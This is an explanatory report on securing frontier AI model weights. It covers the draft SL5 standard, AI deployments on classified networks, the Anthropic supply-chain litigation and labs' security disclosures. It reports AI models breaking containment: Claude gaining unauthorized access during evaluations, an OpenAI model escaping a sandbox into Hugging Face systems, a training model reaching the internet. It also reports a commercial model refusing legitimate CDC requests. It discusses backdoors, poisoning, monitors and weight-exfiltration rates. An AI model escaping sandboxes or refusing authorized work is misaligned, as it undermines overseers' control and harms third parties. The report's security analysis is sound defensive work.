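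The enclaves also need chips that keep data secret from the computers they are plugged into. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally, then encrypt the results before the host computer could read them. A hacker who had taken over the host would see only encrypted data. According to the draft, current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for some of the protection, and commercial chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

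Signing alone is also not enough, because an attacker might combine several approved operations that are each harmless but together leak data. One proposed remedy is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge operations into larger units that engineers have checked as a whole. Nobody yet knows whether either would work for normal training.

Labs can't fix the hardware on short notice, since chip makers settle security features years before a chip goes on sale. Labs also have few suppliers to choose from, which weakens their bargaining position. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage operators from buying components from China.

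### Capping the data that can leave

The most distinctive control in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Most security measures fail if an attacker finds a flaw that the defender doesn't know about, but a slow enough connection still delays the theft because the weights are such a large file.

The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. These speeds are only illustrations, because the draft doesn't specify the actual limit. The last column assumes about four bytes per token of English text.

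| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Text that can leave, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 310 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3.1 million |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 3,100 |

The cap looks attractive because text needs little bandwidth. At 1 megabit a second, an enclave could send out 2.7 billion tokens a day, far more than a research staff could read. AI agents could use much more than people do, and some research produces large files, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity. For example, the enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send only its final answer, or combine results before sending them.

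A 93-day transfer could finish before anyone noticed it. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months, long enough to copy about 4.6 terabytes over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and a thief who first rounded the weights to 4 bits could cut the 93 days to about 23, with some loss of quality. In practice the thief would have to share the connection with legitimate traffic, and the draft calls for monitoring that might catch the extra data. But a lab that sets its limit by assuming it would notice a theft within a week could be badly wrong.

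The cap also works only if the weights are much larger than anything the enclave needs to send out, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Even then, 2.7 billion tokens a day of a model's answers would be good material for distillation if someone got them out of the outer network.

### Vetting staff and screening data

The draft sorts every job at a lab into five sensitivity levels, ranging from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills out a "Private SF-86" modeled on the government form. The lab interviews candidates for the top two levels, along with their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

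Staff with more access have more obligations. Those at the middle level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those one level up must also give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

Only custodians may enter the secure areas unescorted, and at least two must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians from outside companies, needs a custodian as an escort. Parts fail daily in a large training cluster, so the site needs either a lot of escorting or a lot of custodians, and more custodians means more people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

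The draft describes this system as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but leaves open whether it is strong enough. A company can check only records it may lawfully see, which excludes intelligence agencies' files. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. There is also no agreed way to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, which is a large gap because frontier labs employ many of them.

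Thiergart and colleagues think that labs may need the government's help. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 later directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. Just Security reports that the memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. That could give labs better information about applicants, but it would also give the state more influence over whom they hire.

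The lab receives incoming data in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems, where software checks it for poisoned data and other content designed to manipulate a model. The software must check everything a model might read, including code, images and configuration files. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it if there is too much.

Poisoned data that gets past the software may never reach a human reviewer, and the draft describes the best available detection as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Thiergart and colleagues therefore require labs to fund research on detection and to record which software version checked each dataset, so that they can recheck the data when the software improves. If a recheck revealed that a model had trained on poisoned data, the lab would have to decide what to do with the model.

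### Training across several sites

The draft conflicts most clearly with current practice on where training takes place. A single site may not have enough electricity and cooling for the largest training runs, so some companies spread a run over several data centers. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model almost as a single site would. They warn that attackers could intercept or alter traffic on these connections.

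The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to fit within one facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices.

This rule follows from the cap. When several sites train a model together, they regularly exchange updates to its weights, and without compression one full set of updates is about as large as the weights. For a one-terabyte model, exchanging a set once a day would take a connection of about 93 megabits a second. A thief who controlled that connection could copy out the whole model in a day. The cap limits updates and stolen weights alike, so a connection fast enough for this kind of training is too fast to prevent theft.

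Researchers might reduce the conflict by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that each site could do reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its own, with couriers carrying the updates between sites once a day. They call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule.

Relaxing the rule would help only if long-distance connections were safe. The draft requires links between facilities on the outer network to use at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would stop a capable state. The government has stronger encryption devices, but only agencies and their contractors can get them. The devices also cut the connection when they fail, which protects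 secrecy but can interrupt a training run, and the draft leaves open how to provide backups.

The draft is mainly meant for a lab close to automating its own research, which would presumably want as much computing power as it could get. If the lab could protect a model only by training it at one site, it might have to choose between the most secure model and the most capable one. How hard that choice would be depends on how large a single site can become.

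### Facilities that only run finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) avoids much of this conflict by leaving training out. Its design, meant to meet SL5, is for buildings that hold finished models and use them to answer requests (inference). It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, hardware devices that let data pass in one direction only. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each one does what its specification requires.

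Such proofs become much harder as a system grows more complex, so the designers include as few features as possible. Five months earlier, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young described a similar exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every unnecessary step and feature. The result was a design for a custom facility with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. It would be available only intermittently, and its users would have to tolerate delays.

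Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside", which conflicts with the overlay approach. Adding controls to an existing catalog is easier for a lab to adopt and lets researchers do more kinds of work, but the resulting system is complicated and has more places where a flaw could go unnoticed. A purpose-built facility should be easier to defend, though a lab couldn't use it for most of its work. The purpose-built option looks better for a government that needs to run a finished model on secret files. A frontier lab would probably have to use the overlay because it needs to change its models constantly.

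RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and it recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An agency that reads intelligence reports overnight could perhaps work within these restrictions, but they would rule out the design for a company that serves millions of people online.

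RAND also says that the facilities can be built today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 judgment that SL5 was still out of reach, since the new design protects a much narrower activity. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim is an engineering judgment that nobody has tested in a working facility. The design also doesn't protect the model before it arrives, so a spy could already have stolen the weights or planted a backdoor at the lab.

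### How much force the rules have

Agencies and contractors that handle classified information must follow the rules for protecting it, but those rules cover only the government's information. If a lab supplies a model for a secret network, the copy on that network is protected as part of a classified system, while the original can stay in a commercial data center under rules the lab chooses.

No comparable rule requires labs to follow the new AI documents. NIST's draft is voluntary for companies, and it doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve it. The SL5 draft is a first version from a nonprofit group, and a lab that adopted it would certify itself, with its chief security officer or a site manager taking the place of the government official who accredits a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, and they are right to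 worry, because a security officer whose employer is racing its competitors has a strong reason to approve a building that falls slightly short of the standard.

More specific rules may be on the way. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on a framework for an AI data center standard, on "AI705", which adapts Directive 705 to AI facilities, and on a "RAND SL3 Standard" by Jair Aguirre of RAND. Little else about the SL3 standard is public. It could be more useful in the short run than the SL5 draft, since SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders and needs neither new chips nor an air gap. It would not be enough against a serious effort by a state.

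Labs appear to be far from reaching SL5. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs, which suggests the work is still at the prototype stage. Keeping weights off laptops is an SL2 measure, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker also said labs would probably come to keep weights only in data centers.

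## What is known about AI models on classified networks

Agencies rarely describe the AI on their classified networks, but a few deployments have become partly public through announcements, a reporter's visit to a weapons laboratory and two lawsuits. These sources are better evidence of what agencies did than published rules are, but they cover only the systems that someone chose or was required to discuss.

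### OpenAI's model at the nuclear weapons laboratories

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where Los Alamos would share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. Microsoft would help with the installation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*.

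Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) gives the best account of how OpenAI delivered its o3 model to Los Alamos. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. The lab's supercomputers have no connection to the wider internet. Scientists send the model questions from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT.

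Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published by Los Alamos National Laboratory in May, describes the move as under way, while Vox dates it to August, after a period of general scientific use. In its late August announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote only that the move had happened earlier in the year. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on a less protected network.

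Los Alamos holds the weights on its own machine, but its August announcement left out how many people could copy them, whether OpenAI had encrypted them, and what rights OpenAI kept. NNSA published nearly the same text on the same day, so the two announcements are effectively one source.

Neither announcement covered updates. Presumably each update would require another trip with briefcases, which would be slow and would mean that OpenAI can't change the model without the laboratory's cooperation. Vox mentions no newer model, although o3 was about a year old by then. A spy who targeted Venado would want the scientists' questions, the model's answers and the weapons data they draw on.

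A model on the classified network doesn't necessarily have access to all of that data. Vox's reporter saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes that hold nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

The move cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. According to Vox, this is a big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, planned for summer 2026. One is for weapons research and the other for less secret science. Los Alamos is thus resolving the conflict between secrecy and open research partly by buying a second machine. That would be much harder for a frontier lab whose largest cluster is also its most important research tool.

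Los Alamos is also part of the Genesis Mission, a $320 million Energy Department initiative meant to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The White House order that launched it in November 2025 calls for a shared platform of supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models trained on that data. The platform must meet existing rules on classification, suppliers and cybersecurity, and the department must vet outside users and control their access to data and models. These requirements rely mostly on rules written for other kinds of systems, so officials must work out how to protect a model trained on many datasets with different restrictions.

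### Defense and intelligence deployments

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has used the Claude Gov version since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* reports that the department's uses include analyzing data, writing memos and helping to generate battle plans. The US also reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and in its attack on Iran, according to Engadget.

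In February 2026, Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company with products available in classified settings, through third parties. OpenAI then agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on a classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The Pentagon reached more deals on May 1. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported seven companies, while DefenseScoop reported eight. Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, listed Nvidia, Google and SpaceX among the companies.

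Having several suppliers helps with availability. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. The director of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people became dependent on the new model. An enemy who disabled a model that officers used every day could therefore do a lot of damage even if a replacement were ready.

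More suppliers also mean more companies through which a spy could tamper with a model before it reaches the network.

The intelligence agencies' use of AI models is harder to track. News reports cited by the California court indicated that the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Meanwhile, the NNSA had issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The court found it hard to reconcile the government's interest in Mythos with a real fear of sabotage. The agencies may also have judged Mythos too useful to give up.

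### What a deployment announcement can establish

Announcements can show that a model is running on a secret network, and sometimes how it got there, but they are weak evidence of security because the people who write them usually want credit for the deployment. The Los Alamos director described the deployment on Venado as the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government machine of its kind. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company with models on classified networks and at the national laboratories. Both statements may be true, but neither helps an outsider judge whether a spy could copy the weights.

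| Deployment | Who can reach the weights | How changes arrive | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Los Alamos has a copy, but the number of people with access is not public | Not explained in the announcements | The laboratory and a reporter's visit |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic has no access after delivery | A complete new model, tested before use | Anthropic's court evidence, which the government did not rebut |
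| OpenAI's classified cloud service | OpenAI or its cloud provider | OpenAI updates the safety software | OpenAI's own description |
| The May 2026 deals | Not settled by the announcement | Not settled by the announcement | The Pentagon's announcement |

Outsiders can learn somewhat more from government approvals than from announcements, because an official has to examine something before granting an approval. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the court. In June 2025, officials authorized Claude at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are for unclassified government information. Both approvals concern government information, so Anthropic could hold them and still have the weights of its commercial models stolen.

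### From reading secrets to learning them

A model can use secret documents without any change to its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document library and adds the relevant passages to the user's question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Fortune (2026) describes secure systems of this kind as keeping what a model "knows" separate from what it looks up.

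Because the documents are stored separately from the model, the software can check a user's clearance before fetching one, and an agency that deletes a report from the library can be sure the model won't find it there again. The questions, answers and temporary copies still need protection. Fortune warns that documents uploaded to an ordinary commercial model might be used in later training or kept in a cache the provider can see.

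Fine-tuning on the same documents changes the weights and removes these controls. Nobody can identify which weights hold a particular report, so an agency can't reliably delete the report or hide it from some users. Suppose an agency trains one model on both satellite analysis and reports from human spies. An analyst cleared only for the satellite work could ask about a foreign general and get an answer that includes something only a spy close to the general could have known. The model would then have exposed a source, even though the analyst broke no rule.

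Filtering the answers might catch some of these leaks, though researchers have repeatedly extracted parts of models' training data. The agency could instead train a separate model for each group of users. That would preserve compartmentalization, but each model would learn from less data, and connecting facts from different sources may be the main reason to train a model on intelligence.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that military AI models could previously read classified data but not learn from it. The plan would for the first time put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights. The Pentagon wanted to test how well models performed before going ahead.

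The nuclear laboratories could use such training to help check weapons without exploding one. The US carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Vox describes the records as training data for AI that can help with these checks. Vox doesn't specify which models are trained on the records, and they may well be specialized scientific models rather than o3.

### Who could handle weights trained on secrets

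The executive order that governs most US classification dates from 2009 and doesn't mention model weights. Its closest rule is the one on derivative classification, which requires anyone who restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, to carry over the markings from the source. For example, a summary of a Secret report is normally Secret too.

It is unclear whether a file of weights restates the classified reports used in training. The file contains only numbers, but someone may be able to recover parts of the reports from it, and it is very hard to prove that they can't. The cautious choice is to give the weights the highest classification of anything in the training data. There is even less room for judgment with nuclear weapons data, because US law treats information about the design of these weapons as classified from the moment it exists, without an official having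 to decide.

If weights are classified, anyone who handles them needs the right clearance and a reason to have access, and the file has to stay on approved machines. An AI company could not send the model to its usual engineers for repair and would need cleared staff at the government's site. Many of the people who know the model best might not qualify for clearance.

This would also keep most improvements from getting back to the company. It could not copy the tuned weights to its commercial servers or train a public product on the model's answers, because either could leak secrets. Its cleared engineers might be allowed to bring back a general lesson, such as that a certain training method works well on satellite images. Someone would first have to decide that the lesson itself was not secret, and until then the engineers would still remember what they had seen.

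Training a small additional file, called an adapter, can keep the government's secrets separate from the company's property. The adapter modifies the model's behavior while leaving the original weights unchanged. The agency could classify the adapter, and the company would keep its rights to the original weights. This makes ownership clearer, but the agency still has to protect both files because they have to run together on the classified network.

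The Defense Department wants to be able to change AI systems itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 guide that tells contracting officers how to obtain the rights to modify and upgrade military AI, with or without the original contractor. These rights would protect the department if a vendor withdrew. But a frontier lab would have to give the government, and perhaps a competitor working for it, enough access to alter the lab's model weights. Each additional organization with that access is another place where a spy could steal them.

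### What a vendor can do after installation

The Defense Department based its case against Anthropic on a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026, by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

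Anthropic answered that an installed Claude model is static. The company can't view the department's prompts or patch the model like ordinary software. To change anything, it has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

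Most of this came from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government also relied on the testimony about testing. In August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department under a different, broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a vendor can create a supply chain risk without any bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not persuade the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US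 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized.

The dissenting judge read the law as covering deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

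The two rulings disagree more about the law than about the technical facts. The department can refuse a new version of Claude, but it then falls further behind as models improve.

Choices made in training can affect a government user even without sabotage. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no evidence that the agency suspected malice. A similar refusal during a military operation could have serious consequences.

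Testing should catch refusals of that kind if the testers try the right tasks. It is less likely to catch a backdoor, since prompts that resemble normal work may never include the trigger. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the appeals hearing in May, the government raised the possibility that the software contained restrictions it didn't know about. That worry is reasonable for any vendor, but Anthropic stood out because it stated its limits openly. A spy inside a company that had accepted every contract term would be at least as dangerous, and the department's label does not address that risk.

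Cutting off the vendor also creates security risks. Anthropic can't see the scores from Claude Gov's monitor, so if an insider used the model to search for files to steal, the department would have to notice without Anthropic's help. If researchers found a new jailbreak, the department would have to add its own protection or wait for a new version and test it.

### Programs outside the United States

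Other governments face the same choice between relying on a vendor and building more of the system themselves. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence gave Google a £400 million contract for an air-gapped cloud. The air gap should make it difficult for anyone to switch the system off from abroad, but Britain will still depend on an American company for new software. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a French company, whose models will run on infrastructure under French control. This reduces the risk from a foreign government, but not the risk from a spy at Mistral.

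Israel provides the clearest reported case of training a model on intelligence. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying agency, had built a language model using intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. If the report is right, a thief who took the weights might recover private conversations and learn whom the unit listens to and what it can intercept.

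In a 2024 paper, researchers in China linked to the military described ChatBIT, an open model from Meta that they had fine-tuned to answer military questions. Meta could not switch the model off or see what they asked it, but the researchers had to trust that nobody had tampered with a file made by an American company.

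## What frontier labs disclose about their own security

Governments reveal little about how they protect models on classified networks. The companies that make them publish more, including safety policies, risk reports and, since several incidents in the summer of 2026, accounts of what they changed. These documents are good evidence of what a lab has promised. They are most informative when a company admits that it doesn't plan to stop certain attackers, or that something went wrong.

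### Which attackers the labs plan for

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers its security is meant to stop. It calls its current protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The May 2025 version of its policy required models under this standard to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. The standard covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once, but not state programs that single out Anthropic.

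That version also weakened the promise about insiders. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From May 14, 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as an employee who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which covers the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it came eight days before the company first activated ASL-3 for a model.

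Anthropic's 2025 standard therefore roughly matched RAND's SL3 for outsiders but fell short of it on insiders, whom SL3 is also meant to stop.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. For more dangerous models, such as those that could replace the company's whole research staff, it recommends that every developer have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic says it can't commit to this recommendation on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that a careful lab that stopped would fall behind less careful ones.

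That argument is stronger for a mid-ranked lab than for the leader. If several companies have equally good models, a thief who fails at one can try another, so one lab's extra security achieves little. But a thief who wants the best model has to steal it from the leader, so security there makes more difference.

Even SL4 might not be enough for Anthropic's stated purpose. The policy recommends that once models can automate AI research, stealing the weights should not help even attackers "backed by top-tier states" cause a catastrophe. But SL4 is meant to stop only standard state operations, and a model that could do a lab's research would surely attract a top-priority operation. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched separate "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

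OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's controls in some detail but doesn't name any class of outside attacker, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI expects to stop a criminal gang, an ordinary intelligence operation or neither. It lists insiders as a threat and says OpenAI screens, trains and monitors employees and contractors.

Other companies' frameworks from 2025 vary just as much. Google DeepMind's September framework recommended protections aligned with RAND's scale, from SL2 up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, which left out intelligence services. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models against hacking and theft but didn't specify by whom. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their best models, which removes the need to steal them, but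 a spy could still take an unreleased model or tamper with one before its release.

### How the main controls work

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar controls.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers it plans to stop | Non-state attackers and untargeted state hacking | Not specified |
| Attackers it excludes | State programs that target the company, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders | Not specified |
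| Access to weights | Temporary access that needs a reason, a hardware key and another employee's approval (from its 2024 plans) | Multifactor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs |
| Outbound traffic | Clusters block it by default | No live internet for frontier training, and restricted traffic by default for running models |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers of its risk reports, and its own trustees | An internal safety group, a board committee and commercial auditors |

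A hardware key is a small device that an employee must have in hand to log in, so a remote hacker can't get in with a stolen password alone. The approval rule guards against an employee who has a genuine login but bad intentions.

Sella Nevo's hypothetical example of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of being willing to steal the weights, also shows how requiring a second person's approval can reduce the risk of insider theft. The chance that at least one employee is willing is about 64%, but the chance that at least two are is only about 26% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹), and those two would have to find each other. The requirement helps less against an intelligence service, which can recruit two employees, or recruit one and hack the other's account.

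Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools for working with a model without accessing the weights file, and to plant fake weights on its systems as decoys. An honest employee has no reason to open a decoy, so an attempt to open one is a strong sign of an intruder. Anthropic published these plans in October 2024 as non-binding descriptions, though it said many of the measures were already in place.

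When outbound traffic is blocked by default, a machine in the cluster can send data only to approved destinations, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't simply copy the weights to a server abroad. This is weaker than the draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data, because a thief who controls an approved connection can use its full speed. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it also described early limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold weights, but it didn't publish the figures.

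Labs also separate research from production, so that an experiment that goes wrong can't reach the systems that serve customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company has typically run training and evaluation in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in those sandboxes.

Much of that work came from a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.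 It didn't say how many remain, so outsiders can't compare the number with the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted.

The drive did not cover the evaluations that outside organizations run on Anthropic's models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in which an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a follow-up letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. That may be right, but a lab that gives other organizations access to powerful models also depends on their security.

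### OpenAI's move to offline training

OpenAI also made its largest changes after a containment failure. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which jobs could safely resume.

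OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company also redesigned its networks so that compromising one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

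A misconfigured network service left a gap in the new design, and on September 20 a model in training got limited internet access through it and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

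In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert had a lower priority or the staff missed the target.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes how the company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI puts three barriers around a model in training: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they alert the security team and stop the job automatically.

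A central control system can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own code. If the control system itself fails, the output also stops. This should fix technical delays in carrying out a stop order. It would not have made people decide faster in September, although the automatic stop might have made their decision unnecessary.

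*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models still learn to search and read web pages, but now practice on a stored version of the web. This may also help a little against data poisoning, since an attacker can't change a stored page during a training run and engineers can screen the copy in advance. It doesn't remove poison that was already on a page when OpenAI saved it.

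OpenAI continually has its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports results including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It's reassuring that the company looked hard enough to find these flaws and published them. But another country's intelligence service may soon have models that can find similar flaws, if it doesn't already. The service would first have to get code or a model running inside the cluster, whereas OpenAI's test models start there.

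These protections are strongest in the research environment. Before a public release, OpenAI lets employees use a model outside that environment for ordinary work. At this stage the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behavior. A spy who could manipulate such a model might learn far more than most employees know, because the model can read material from many teams.

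OpenAI made these changes to guard against its own models rather than spies. They also stop some thieves, such as an outsider who has taken over one machine, but they do little to stop an engineer who has permission to handle the weights from stealing them.

The episode is still some of the best public evidence of the burden that stronger security places on a working lab. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but told Axios that its durability would depend partly on market pressure.

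### Who checks the labs

The companies do most of the checking themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further in principle, arguing that labs should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI says it is still working toward a full safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

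OpenAI also pays for commercial security audits. A SOC 2 Type II auditor checks whether a company's controls operated as described over some months, and ISO 27001 certification confirms that the company manages security systematically. Banks and software firms undergo the same audits. These audits would expose a careless company, but they don't test whether an intelligence service could steal a model.

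Anthropic publishes risk reports and, for its most capable models, promises review by at least one disinterested outside expert. Since April 2026, its Long-Term BenefitRust, whose trustees are separate from management, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewer. This is more independent than review by an internal committee, but assessing a written argument about a model's overall risk doesn't test security the way an attempt to steal the weights would.

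The reports do include some embarrassing facts. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used models without permission, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized use from an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

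Outside organizations have scrutinized labs more after real failures than through routine oversight. After the Hugging Face incident, the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. Anthropic said in August that it planned to have METR review its own incidents.

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and that some labs were much further behind. This was an informal judgment by someone who worked with the companies, and it predates the changes of 2026.

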